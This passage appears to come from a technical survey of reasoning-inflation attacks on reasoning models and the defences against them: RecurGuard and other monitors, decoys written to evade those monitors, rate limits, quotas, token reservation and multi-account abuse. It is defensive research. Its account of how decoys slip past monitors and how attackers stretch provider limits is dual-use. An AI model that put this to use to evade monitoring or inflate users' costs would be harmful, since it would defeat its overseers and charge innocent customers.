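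A screening model that reasons can also become a target. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text can make guardrails reason far longer than normal. Such a model therefore needs its own token cap, and the operator has to decide what happens to a request when the check reaches that cap. Letting the request through gives attackers a way past the screen, but blocking it lets them shut out honest users.

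Mistaken refusals fall mainly on people with unusual but legitimate questions. A puzzle designer may ask whether a puzzle has a solution, a scheduler may want proof that no timetable satisfies all the constraints, and a researcher may ask about an unsolved problem. A judge told to look for impossible requirements could flag all of these requests. At 10,000 legitimate requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 100 are wrongly flagged. The operator can reduce the harm by giving a flagged request a smaller token budget, or by asking the user to confirm it, instead of refusing it.

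Altered source text is harder for users to notice. Someone who asks about a contract's late-payment terms may need the exact wording, and a paraphrase can turn "may" into "will" or drop an exception. Program code can stop working after a small change. An application that cleans its sources should therefore keep the originals, quote from them, and label any answer based on an edited copy.

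## Can inflated reasoning be recognised while it is being generated?

A monitor can examine a response while the model is generating it and stop the run partway. It has better evidence than an input screen, because a decoy that looks harmless in a document can make the model write thousands of tokens about Sudoku in its reasoning trace. However, someone still pays for the tokens generated before the alarm, and customers who don't receive the trace can't use a monitor that needs to read it.

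### Length alone

The simplest monitor counts tokens. Aziz and Kibria tested two rules of this kind in June 2026 as baselines for RecurGuard, their own detector. They used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One rule was the 99th-percentile threshold described earlier. The other used a z-score, which measures distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (length − average normal length) / standard deviation of normal lengths

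It flagged any output with a z-score above 3. Each rule amounts to a single cut-off in tokens, and the two differ only in how the developer sets it.

Both rules caught all 100 OverThink runs and all 50 ExtendAttack runs, but one also flagged 69% of the model's normal answers to HumanEval's programming problems, and the other flagged 80%. The cut-offs came from short reading-comprehension questions, which normally took about 357 tokens, so the rules were largely detecting requests for programs.

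A length alarm that stops the run is just a token cap, with the drawbacks for users described earlier. An alarm differs from a cap only when it triggers a milder response, such as a closer check or a question to the user.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

How useful an alarm is depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a fraction f of requests are attacks, then

false alarms per attack caught = ((1 − f) / f) × (false positive rate / detection rate)

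Suppose one in 1,000 code requests is an attack. A rule that catches every attack but wrongly flags 69% of normal requests raises about 689 false alarms for each attack it catches. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, it would raise about 10. If only one in 10,000 requests were an attack, both figures would be about ten times higher.

A detector in this example would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to raise no more than one false alarm per attack. Demonstrating a rate that low takes far more data than these papers use. By the method Aziz and Kibria use for their 95% confidence intervals, a detector would have to process about 3,800 normal requests without a false alarm. Their test sets contain 100 to 200 normal requests per task.

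### Limits for each task or account

A developer could set a separate length cut-off for each task, so that programming runs are compared only with other programming runs. The length rules in the RecurGuard benchmark didn't do this, and another of its results suggests that separate cut-offs might not have been enough. A baseline that flags any output with fewer than five answer tokens flagged 17% of the normal programming runs. If those runs lacked an answer because they had hit the token limit, they were as long as the longest attacks, and no length cut-off could have separated the two.

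The closest test of limits based on normal use comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, a defence for servers with many users. It records the running time, peak memory, peak processor load, input length and output length of each request, and combines them into two scores. The normal range for each score depends on the lower and upper quartiles of past honest requests, Q1 and Q3:

normal range = Q1 − λ(Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + λ(Q3 − Q1)

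where a larger λ makes the range wider. A user whose requests fall outside both ranges loses reputation, and the limit on that user's output falls with it:

output limit = minimum + (reputation / starting reputation) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the average length of an honest output. Past this limit, the software makes the end marker steadily more likely instead of cutting the response off at once.

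Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six models, with honest requests that included programming and difficult science questions. It caught 98% of AutoDoS attacks on average and nearly all of two other kinds. About 99% of the requests it flagged were attacks, though that share depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. If half the test requests were attacks, the false positive rate would be about 1%, which would produce about 10 false alarms for every attack in traffic where one request in 1,000 is an attack. The AutoDoS results for one model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, contain an error: they list perfect precision and recall but an F1 score of 0.95, when F1 is an average of the two and should be 1.

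The test does not show whether inflated reasoning can be recognised while it is being generated, because none of the six models had a reasoning stage. Their outputs for legitimate requests were probably much shorter than a reasoning model's, which made attacks easier to spot. Each account has its own output limit, but the normal range is based on legitimate requests from all users together.

A baseline drawn from one account's history has a different weakness. Gu and colleagues warn that an attack can distort the baseline used to measure it, and an abuser who sends puzzles that need long reasoning from the first day will make long reasoning look normal for that account. Account history should be more useful against indirect abuse, where the account holder is innocent and past requests were mostly ordinary. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents that compares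 prompt growth with the session's first turn. The rule ignores small absolute increases, because even a harmless increase can be a large multiple of a tiny first prompt.

A run's length could also be compared with the length predicted for that request. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a trained predictor gave much longer estimates for questions altered by an overthinking attack than for ordinary ones. A high estimate could therefore serve as a warning, but a rule that flags only runs longer than predicted could miss the attack because the prediction rises too.

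Some abuse will fall below the threshold whatever the baseline. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, notes that slow abuse can stay within the normal variation of difficult tasks. Lowering the threshold catches more of this abuse but also interrupts more legitimate work.

### Comparing the reasoning with the question

RecurGuard looks at what the trace is about as well as how it develops. It splits the trace into chunks of 64 words and uses a small language model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For each new chunk, RecurGuard calculates three signals:

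- **Recurrence rate** is the share of the previous 20 chunks that have a similarity above 0.70 to the new one.
- **Volume growth** is the average distance between recent chunks with the new one included, minus the average without it. It is near zero or negative when the new chunk covers old ground.
- **Task-conditioned progress** is the chunk's similarity to the question minus its highest similarity to any earlier chunk.

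In symbols, the third signal is

progress = sim(chunk, question) − max sim(chunk, earlier chunk)

Suppose a chunk about a Sudoku grid has a similarity of 0.05 to a question about a football match and 0.85 to an earlier chunk about the same grid. Its progress is −0.80. A chunk that rechecks a calculation the user asked for might be just as similar to earlier text but have a similarity of 0.45 to the question, so its progress would be −0.40.

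RecurGuard flags a chunk as suspicious if recurrence is above 0.20, volume growth is below 0.01 and progress is below −0.738. It stops the run after three suspicious chunks in a row. It ignores the first two chunks, so it cannot stop a run before 320 words.

Aziz and Kibria chose these thresholds using only normal traces, taking the most sensitive setting that raised no false alarms on 50 reading-comprehension questions and 30 examples each of programming, mathematics and news summaries. RecurGuard then caught 99% of OverThink runs and 92% of ExtendAttack runs, and flagged none of 150 reading-comprehension questions not used in the calibration. With so few questions, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

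RecurGuard flagged one of 100 normal programming answers. It flagged none of the 30 used for calibration, so its false alarm rate on the other 70 was about 1.4%. This is far lower than the length rules' 69% and 80%, but the comparison favours RecurGuard because its thresholds took programming answers into account and theirs did not.

Stopping the OverThink runs saved about 92% of their tokens. Those runs averaged 8,155 tokens, so RecurGuard typically stopped them after about 650, less than twice the length of a normal response. But a stopped run leaves the user without an answer. An application could rerun the question without the suspicious document, which would bring the total to about 1,000 tokens if the second run were normal in length. Aziz and Kibria measured the tokens saved but did not test whether the user could still get an answer.

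### One signal does nearly all the work

Aziz and Kibria also tested the signals separately and in combination, using OverThink runs and normal reading-comprehension questions.

| Signals used | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | 100% | 4.7% |
| Volume growth | 100% | 5.3% |
| Recurrence rate and volume growth | 100% | 4.0% |
| Task-conditioned progress | 99% | 0% |
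| All three | 99% | 0% |

The progress signal alone did as well as the full detector. The other two signals measure repetition in the trace, which also occurs in legitimate reasoning whenever a model checks its work. Progress is the only signal that also uses the user's question.

The paper includes a theorem about what an attacker must do to evade this signal. Write a for a chunk's similarity to the question and r for its highest similarity to an earlier chunk. The signal stays quiet when a − r is at least −0.738, so an attacker who never triggers it must keep

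a ≥ r − 0.738

This is just the alarm condition rearranged. It doesn't include length, so it doesn't imply that an attack that evades the detector must be short. A model that repeated one passage word for word would have r = 1, and could continue indefinitely without triggering an alarm if the passage's similarity to the question were at least 0.262.

For the same reason, RecurGuard will probably miss much of the abuse described earlier. Chatter Attack makes a model repeatedly restart the user's own problem, so each attempt stays close to the question. In ReasoningBomb, the question is itself a puzzle, so working on the puzzle counts as progress. Aziz and Kibria tested neither attack, and they limit their claims to decoys injected into the prompt.

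### Decoys written to evade the monitor

Aziz and Kibria tested the detector against an informed attacker, using decoys designed to evade it. One kind of decoy used vocabulary from the user's topic, and another stayed close to the user's task. They ran 100 of each on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares the results with the baselines and with the paper's second monitor, which checks the final answer.

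| Detector | OverThink | ExtendAttack | On-topic decoys | Task-aligned decoys | Normal code flagged | Normal summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th-percentile length | 100% | 100% | 94% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
| Length z-score | 100% | 100% | 99% | 10% | 80% | 1% |
| Unusually compressible text | 100% | 96% | 3% | 1% | 27% | 2% |
| Missing answer | 98% | 92% | 31% | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Final-answer check | 100% | 96% | 38% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
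| RecurGuard | 99% | 92% | 21% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The on-topic decoys produced 11.9 times the normal output (roughly 4,200 tokens), and about half evaded both RecurGuard and the final-answer check. The length rules caught 94% and 99% of them, because the output was far longer than normal, even though it was only about half as long as OverThink's. A length rule is therefore worth keeping alongside a meaning-based monitor, provided the developer can find a cut-off that suits the application.

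The task-aligned decoys escaped both monitors every time but produced only 2.2 times the normal output, about 800 tokens. Aziz and Kibria suggest that reasoning close to the user's question leads the model towards an answer. This result is the main evidence that evading the monitors limits how much an attack can lengthen the output, but it comes from one kind of decoy on one small model. An automated search might find decoys that evade the monitors and produce longer outputs. Two other evasion attempts produced at most 1.5 times the normal output, but Aziz and Kibria tried each only three times.

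### When the customer can't read the trace

The results so far depend on having the full trace. When RecurGuard had only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, its detection rate for OverThink fell to 16.7% (5 of 30 attacked runs). A summary leaves out much of the repetition that RecurGuard detects. RecurGuard could not monitor Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning because the reasoning blocks were empty.

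For these cases, Aziz and Kibria propose the Query Drift Monitor, which checks the final answer. It splits the answer into 80-word passages, measures how similar each is to the user's question, and flags the response if the average is below 0.318. An empty answer scores zero, so the monitor always flags it. The method caught all 30 attacked runs on Sonnet 4.5, but only after the model had generated the whole response, so it saved no tokens.

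It also flagged 89% of normal news summaries, because the user's request only asked for a summary of an article, while a good summary is about the article's subject. Aziz and Kibria suggest comparing the summary with the source document instead. That should reduce false alarms on normal summaries, but a planted decoy is part of the source document, so an answer about the decoy might look relevant.

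The final-answer check also works only if the attack affects the answer. Kumar and colleagues' decoys left o1's SQuAD answers correct, so the monitor would not have flagged the attack.

A customer in that position still has the token count. OpenAI's usage figures, for example, include reasoning tokens even though the trace is hidden. If an application normally uses a few hundred tokens, an increase of several thousand on one document would be easy to notice. By then those tokens have been used, but the application can stop sending that document to the model. This matters when thousands of users ask questions about the same poisoned page.

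### A second model that reads along

A language model can look for problems that simple similarity scores miss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built the Reasoning Safety Monitor, which uses one model to check another's reasoning during generation. It works as follows:

1. The software splits the trace into steps at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there is no break.
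2. It sends the monitoring model the original problem and all the reasoning so far.
3. The monitoring model checks the newest step for six faults: misunderstanding the task, faulty logic, miscalculation, looping, drifting from the goal, and concluding without reasoning.
4. If it finds one, the software stops the main model.

The monitor's instructions are not to flag guesses or self-questioning, since these are a normal part of reasoning. The monitor needs no special training. On 600 faulty traces, it found the first bad step 92% of the time with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 90% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Because the Qwen model is open, a provider could run the monitor on it without sending customers' reasoning to another company.

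Wang and colleagues also used 100 everyday-knowledge questions to test it during generation against OverThink and Deadlock. Deadlock traps a model in a loop by manipulating the model's internal representation of a token.

| Model and attack | Average tokens without monitor | With monitor | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OverThink | 939 | 273 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Deadlock | 8,192 | 52 | 0.6% |
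| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, OverThink | 8,249 | 16 | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Deadlock | 5,828 | 203 | 3.5% |

The last column compares each monitored run with the same attack without monitoring, so it isn't an amplification factor. The paper reports the 0.2% figure as 0.02 times, ten times the value its token counts give.

The OverThink result for the Llama model comes from a weak attack that produced 939 tokens on average, whereas Aziz and Kibria's version drew about 8,000 from the same model on a different dataset. In the 16-token result, the monitor stopped the typical run after about one short sentence, before the model could do any useful work. This keeps the operator's bill down, but the user gets nothing unless the application retries with cleaned input.

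On normal reasoning, the monitor left about 98% of correct traces uninterrupted in one benchmark and 94% in another. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, even the better figure means about 21 false alarms for each attack, assuming the monitor catches every attack. These benchmarks also contain only traces without errors. Reasoning models often make mistakes and then correct them, but this monitor stops at the first wrong step, so it could interrupt many runs that would have ended with the right answer.

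The monitor had little effect on accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o's score on GSM8K stayed at 91.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 76.2% to 78.0% on the same problems but fell from 85.0% to 82.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GSM8K solutions are short, so they give the model little chance to go wrong and recover.

### What the second model costs

The monitor runs alongside the main model, so it adds little delay. Average response time on GSM8K fell by 14% with the monitor, probably because it cut some runs short. Under Deadlock, one model's response time fell from more than 428 seconds to less than 4.

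The number of tokens the monitor reads is a bigger problem, and Wang and colleagues' efficiency figures cover only the main model's tokens and the response time. Each check includes the full reasoning so far, so the monitor reads the first step again every time. For a trace of T tokens split into steps of s tokens,

tokens read ≈ T² / (2s) + T/2

If a monitor rereads the trace so far after every 100-token step, an honest 8,000-token trace takes 80 checks, and the monitor reads about 324,000 tokens, 40 times the length of the trace. At the Claude Opus 4.7 prices used earlier, that would cost $1.62, compared with $0.20 to generate the trace. A monitoring model at a tenth of the price would cost 16 cents, or 80% of the cost of the trace. The monitor's instructions, sent with every check, and its written verdicts would add to these costs.

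Caching the repeated text would reduce the bill. Longer steps would also reduce it, since 500-token steps cut the monitor's input to about 68,000 tokens, but the monitor would react later. An operator could also send only the most recent steps, but this would make it harder to detect that the reasoning had drifted from its original goal.

This overhead falls mostly on honest users with hard problems, because the monitor stops an obvious attack early but reads a long proof to the end. It makes more sense to start the second model only after an easily computed signal, such as an unusual token count. In an application whose normal responses take 400 tokens, a check that begins at 2,000 would add no overhead for most users.

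### Loops and signals from inside the model

Some runs get stuck repeating themselves, and a simple rule can recognise them. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counts a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. The paper uses this rule to measure loops, but the same check could stop them with little risk to honest users, because a model that has repeated itself 20 times is unlikely to be making progress. The check cannot show whether someone caused the loop deliberately, since all the reasoning models in the study sometimes looped on ordinary competition mathematics when the software always picked the most probable next token.

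The rule reacts late, since a repeated 100-token passage takes about 1,900 tokens to reach the twentieth copy. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, try to predict loops before the repetition starts. They found that models often go round in circles with different wording before they start repeating themselves exactly. Their detector averages the model's hidden states over each sentence and gives the sentence a score, x, for how much it resembles looping. It then keeps a running total:

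total = max(0, previous total + x − r)

where r is the typical score for normal reasoning. One odd sentence has little effect, but a series of them pushes the total up. The alarm sounds only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight open models, the method predicted 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. Its false positive rate was 24% to 34%, far too high for stopping runs automatically. The early warning may also save too few tokens to justify many false alarms. Suppose a 100-token loop starts at token 4,000 under a cap of 32,000. Stopping at a warning 1,500 tokens before the loop would save 29,500 tokens. The simple rule would stop the run at about token 5,900 and save 26,100, nearly 90% as many.

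*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that uses a different internal signal, attention, meaning the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. RADAR tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output, and whether it focuses on the same words in both. A small classifier combines these measurements with the length so far and sorts the run into direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or looping. It chose the right category 89.8% of the time on average across five models.

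The warnings came well before the model started to repeat itself. The table gives average token positions for successful attacks, with the warning threshold set at 50% combined confidence in the two harmful categories.

| Cause of the overlong reasoning | Warning | Start of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Recur, which provokes excessive reflection | 75 | 994 |
| LoopLLM, which provokes loops | 997 | 2,141 |
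| Questions with missing premises | 450 | 4,447 |

Waiting for more certainty uses up this lead. At 80% confidence, the warning for Recur came at token 1,052, after repetition had started. RADAR's 89.8% accuracy over four categories also doesn't measure how often it mistakes useful reflection for excessive reflection. An operator would need that false positive rate, because this error would hurt people with hard problems.

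RADAR can also shift the model's attention back towards its normal pattern instead of stopping the run. This reduced the share of runs that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2% across the five models. Accuracy on normal questions rose on four models and fell by 0.8 percentage points on the fifth. Nearly three-quarters of the loops remained, so this method can't replace a cap.

### What only the provider can do

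Only whoever runs the model can use its hidden states and attention. For a closed model, that is the provider, which can also read the full trace even when the customer receives only a summary or nothing. The provider can respond to an alarm with budget forcing, whereas a customer can at best cancel the whole request. The provider can also compare runs across accounts and notice that the same web page is inflating reasoning for hundreds of customers, each of whom may see only one odd bill.

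A provider could run a monitor such as RecurGuard on the full reasoning trace and, without revealing the trace, warn the customer that much of the reasoning had nothing to do with the question. The customer could then check the document, ask for a refund or stop using the source. Under metered billing, the provider earns money from the wasted tokens, so customers may have to ask for such a warning.

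A provider with full access still has trouble recognising abuse when a paying customer sends hard puzzles. *OTora* describes excessive but correct reasoning as "operationally indistinguishable from benign execution". The provider may find better evidence in the account's other requests, such as the number of similar puzzles sent that day.

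## How far do rate limits, quotas and pricing contain the abuse?

A limit on an account's total usage, like a token cap, doesn't depend on telling abusive requests from legitimate ones. A rate limit restricts usage over a short period, usually a minute, while a quota restricts it over a day or a month. Either can count requests or tokens.

### Counting requests or counting tokens

OpenAI limits both requests and tokens, and a customer who reaches either limit has to wait. A customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can run out of requests after 20 short questions, with most of the tokens unused. Output-length abuse usually reaches the token limit first.

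A limit on output tokens contains output-length abuse better than a limit on requests alone. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the lowest standard limits for the Claude Opus 4 models as 1,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. If each response used 20,000 output tokens, the output limit would allow 20 requests a minute, whereas the request limit alone would allow all 1,000, or 20 million output tokens.

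Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, a standard method in which "token" originally meant a unit of allowance, not a piece of text. The bucket refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity, and each use takes something out:

allowance now = min(capacity, previous allowance + refill rate × time elapsed) − amount used

Over any period of t minutes, an account can use at most bucket capacity + refill rate × t tokens. With a capacity of 400,000 tokens and a refill rate of 400,000 a minute, the account can use 800,000 tokens in the first minute after an idle spell and 4.4 million in the first ten. A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts. Anthropic says it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

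### Reserving tokens that may never be used

A token bucket can easily limit the number of requests, because each request counts as one. Limiting output tokens is harder, because the server has to admit a request before its output length is known. The server can reserve the maximum the request might use and return what it doesn't use, or deduct tokens as the model generates them and risk overshooting the limit.

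The table compares the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with those of AWS and Databricks, which offer other developers' models. The AWS rules come from *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* and *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, and the Databricks rules from *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*.

| Service | How output counts towards token limits | Does a high requested maximum use up the allowance? |
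|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The request counts as its requested maximum, or as an estimate from its length if that is larger | Yes |
| Anthropic | Actual output counts as the model generates it | No |
| Google, Gemini API | Output doesn't count; the limit covers input only | No |
| AWS, bedrock-runtime | The service deducts the maximum at the start and corrects the figure later | Yes, until the response ends |
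| AWS, bedrock-mantle | The service reserves the maximum from the input limit and counts actual output against a separate limit | Yes, until the response ends |
| Databricks | The service reserves the maximum and credits back what the response didn't use | Yes, until the response ends |

These rules also apply to hidden reasoning. It counts towards the requested maximum at OpenAI, as described earlier, and towards rate limits at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*.

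Reservation protects capacity but restricts honest customers who need long reasoning. If each request reserves the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI recommends to newcomers, a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute allows six requests a minute, however short the responses are. On Databricks, the limit for GPT-5 is 5,000 output tokens a minute, so a request with a 25,000-token maximum would exceed it before generating anything. Developers on AWS who forget to set a maximum can have the same problem, because the service then reserves the model's largest possible output, which may be 64,000 tokens.

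These rules push developers towards tighter token caps, which also limit abuse. OpenAI advises setting the maximum close to the expected response length. Anthropic's rules do not create this pressure. Anthropic says in its guide that there is "no rate limit downside" to a higher maximum, so its customers' only reason to lower the cap is to reduce their bill.

Deducting tokens as they are generated wastes no allowance, but the service must decide what to do if the allowance runs out partway through a response. If it only rejects new requests, 50 responses already running under a 32,000-token cap could add up to 1.6 million tokens. AWS's bedrock-mantle service stops generation instead. This enforces the limit strictly, but a planted document that inflates a few responses could cause the service to cut off normal responses on the same account.

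AWS's other service can let usage exceed the quota even though it reserves tokens at the start. On several recent Claude models, each output token uses ten tokens of quota, but the initial deduction counts each token of the requested maximum as one. Excluding the prompt, a response that uses its full maximum of 20,000 tokens has 20,000 deducted at the start and 200,000 in total by the end. AWS adjusts the deduction periodically during generation, which should catch some of the excess before the response finishes.

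The extra weight on output helps the limit contain long responses. A 250-token puzzle that leads to 20,000 tokens of output uses 200,250 tokens of quota, while summarising a 20,000-token document in 250 tokens uses 22,500. Without the weighting, both would use 20,250.

Wong (2026), in *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption*, proposes separating pricing from admission. The seller uses expected consumption to decide which service to offer and at what price, then accepts the job only if its worst-case consumption fits the remaining capacity. In a test on synthetic data, the method earned 94.8% of the revenue earned by a seller who knew the true averages. The theory assumes that average consumption within each customer group stays the same. An attack would change that average, but the worst-case check would still hold.

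Google's input limit doesn't count output, so a short puzzle that produces a long response uses very little of it. Google also limits spending, which reflects output, to $10 in any ten minutes on its lowest paid tier and $200 on the two higher tiers. Whether the spending limit applies depends on the account's billing history. At $10 per million output tokens, $10 pays for 50 responses of 20,000 tokens. The free tier has no spending limit, only limits on requests and input.

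### What a daily quota allows

Suppose a provider gives each account 300,000 output tokens a day. The average outputs that Liu and colleagues measured on Qwen3-32B show how much that quota allows. The last column assumes the provider instead deducts a full 32,768-token cap for every request and refunds nothing.

| Request | Average output tokens | Requests a day | Requests a day without refunds |
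|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual question | 1,394 | 215 | 9 |
| Competition mathematics problem | 12,662 | 23 | 9 |
| ReasoningBomb puzzle | 19,698 | 15 | 9 |

The quota limits how much any one account can waste. At $25 per million output tokens, the Claude Opus 4.7 price used earlier, a fully used quota is worth $7.50 a day, or $225 over 30 days. At $2.15 per million, a mid-2025 price for DeepSeek-R1, the 30-day total is about $19. The provider's costs are probably lower than list prices, but a quota that keeps a $20 subscription from losing money on one model may not do so on another.

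The quota restricts the mathematician almost as much as the attacker. Cutting it to 100,000 tokens would limit the attacker to five puzzles a day and the mathematician to seven problems. Someone who asks 50 factual questions a day wouldn't notice. A provider can therefore tighten the quota without upsetting most customers, but the few who object will include those who bought the service for its reasoning.

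### Message allowances and measured usage

Consumer subscriptions have often limited messages instead of tokens. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT Plus then allowed 80 GPT-4o messages every three hours, and that Google's Gemini for Workspace allowed 500 uses a month. At Qwen3-32B's average output lengths, 80 factual questions would take about 112,000 output tokens, 80 competition problems about 1 million, and 80 attack puzzles about 1.6 million. The same message allowance would therefore let an abuser use about 14 times as much computation as someone asking simple questions.

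An allowance based on measured usage closes this gap, but it makes the service less predictable than a message limit does, because subscribers can't tell in advance how many tokens a question will take. Heavy legitimate users lose the most. For example, a mathematician who could send 80 problems under a message limit might use up a token allowance after 23.

Measuring usage in tokens also means that indirect abuse uses up some of the subscriber's allowance. If a decoy in a web page adds 7,000 reasoning tokens to a response, a message allowance still falls by one message, but the added tokens reduce a token allowance by as much as five extra factual questions would.

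### Ten requests a minute

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports the clearest test of what one account can do within a request limit. The researchers' software searches for short prompts that draw long responses, using only response length as feedback. In their examples, the search cost about 2 to 44 cents at the prices they list. They then sent attack prompts at ten a minute, which they describe as a typical limit on commercial services.

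The attack targeted a server with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards running an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server computing for around four minutes. After the 80th prompt, eight minutes into the attack, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed or timed out.

A standard result from queueing theory explains why ten requests a minute were enough:

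average number running at once = arrivals per minute × minutes each one takes

With ten requests arriving each minute and each taking four minutes to answer, 40 responses run at the same time. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that delays grew steadily until about the 40th prompt, then more slowly as the first responses finished. A limit of five requests a minute would still allow 20 long responses at once.

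In their headline result, throughput fell to as little as 1% of its original level. The introduction links this figure to a server with 16 Ascend processors, but the detailed experiments describe the four-card server and another with eight Ascend processors, so it is unclear which test produced the figure.

The four-card server was also very slow. Its performance still dropped markedly when the researchers capped responses at 256 tokens, although ten such responses a minute total at most 43 tokens a second. By comparison, *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) measured about 779 output tokens a second from a 7-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A10G. An honest customer requesting ten medium-length answers a minute could have caused much the same slowdown on the four-card server.

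The larger test is more relevant to commercial services. It ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, at the same rate of ten prompts a minute. Even with a detector for repeated text, the service collapsed after several tens of prompts. A large provider has many such servers, so one account could occupy only a small part of its capacity, but if a company runs its own model on a single server, one account could occupy all of it.

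A token limit would help only if it were low enough. Ten responses a minute at the full 32,768 tokens total 327,680 tokens, within Anthropic's 400,000-token limit for the Opus 4 models. Databricks' limit of 20,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 4.6 would allow less than one such response a minute, but it would also slow any customer with several hard problems to solve.

### What tighter request limits cost

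Lower request limits leave capacity unused because they reject requests even when the server isn't busy. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* measured this using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with 27 clients sending a total of 210 requests a minute. With a limit of five requests a minute per client, the server generated about 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 without a limit. Looser limits raised output to as much as 747 tokens a second, but response times rose for everyone because the busiest clients again took most of the capacity.

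Request limits can also waste work the server has already done. Khan and colleagues analysed a day of traffic from 34 applications on Microsoft's Copilot platform, where about 27% of user requests needed more than one model call. If an account reaches its limit partway through a chain of calls, the user gets no answer and the tokens used by the earlier calls, which could number more than 30,000, are wasted. The researchers propose limiting whole chains instead of single calls, setting a separate limit for each application, and enforcing the limits only when the servers are overloaded.

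No single request rate separates abuse from heavy use in the data. More than 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute, while the busiest sent up to about 10,000. Normal rates differed widely between applications, so some users whose rates looked excessive may have been using an application that makes many calls.

### More than one account

An attacker with 100 accounts has 100 times the allowance of one account. Liu and colleagues describe a threat of this kind, in which several accounts on free or flat-price plans attack the same provider. In their server simulation, attack puzzles made up as much as 10% of requests. To reach that share on a service with 100,000 honest requests a day, an attacker would need to send about 11,100 puzzles a day, which would take about 740 accounts with the daily quota described above. At $20 each, the accounts would cost nearly $15,000 a month, while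 free accounts would require only the effort of creating them.

Providers apply limits above the level of a single access key, which makes it harder for users to multiply their allowance. OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and project, Anthropic for each organisation, and Google for each project. Creating more keys within the same organisation or project therefore doesn't increase the allowance, but opening a new organisation under another name may still do so.

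Payment requirements and waiting periods add expense and delay to each new account. Google moves a customer to its second paid tier after $100 of spending and three days, and to the third after $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits as a precaution against fraud and abuse. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* says payment history and fraudulent usage can affect an account's default quotas.

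An attacker can get around some of these limits by splitting the attack across new accounts. Twenty accounts on Google's lowest paid tier could together spend $200 every ten minutes, as much as one account on a higher tier, without that tier's waiting period. They would still need working payment methods, and each would have a monthly cap of $250.

These precautions also delay honest new customers. A start-up whose product becomes popular in its first two weeks can't yet qualify for Google's third tier, so it may hit the second tier's monthly cap of $2,000 unless Google makes an exception. Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number or an official document, could replace some of the waiting. But they exclude people who can't provide the documents, require the provider to store sensitive data, and don't stop someone using a stolen account. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues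 tested how well such checks work.

Organisation-wide limits create a different problem for developers, because all the users of an application share its allowance. At 20,000 tokens per response, an abusive user of a chatbot could fill a limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute with 20 puzzles, and everyone else would see errors. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for individual users, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. This is difficult for developers who don't require users to log in, since they can't reliably tell when two visits come from the same person.

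Automatic retries can make such an outage worse. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so an application that keeps resending them uses up the allowance it is waiting for. If both the application and OpenAI's software library retry, the attempts multiply. OpenAI recommends limiting the number of attempts and the total time they take.

### What metered prices deter

Metered pricing deters direct abuse more strongly when the model is expensive. Ten responses a minute at 32,768 tokens each would cost about $42 an hour at $2.15 per million output tokens, and about $490 an hour at $25 per million. Either cost should discourage vandals, though a competitor might pay the lower one for an afternoon. Li and colleagues note that attackers can also reach some open models through services that offer free usage.

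Against indirect abuse, a higher price per token deters nobody and only increases the innocent customer's loss.

Providers could also exploit metered prices. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that reports token counts accurately but manipulates generation so that its model writes more billable tokens. In that scenario, the customer can read the extra text. When the reasoning is hidden, a customer who notices a sudden increase in tokens may be unable to tell whether a planted document, a harder question or the provider caused it.

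### Spending caps and alerts

A spending cap limits the customer's loss, whatever caused it. Anthropic sets monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. The rate limit does little to slow the loss. At Claude Opus 4.7's price, an account that used its full limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute would spend $10 a minute and reach the lowest cap in 50 minutes.
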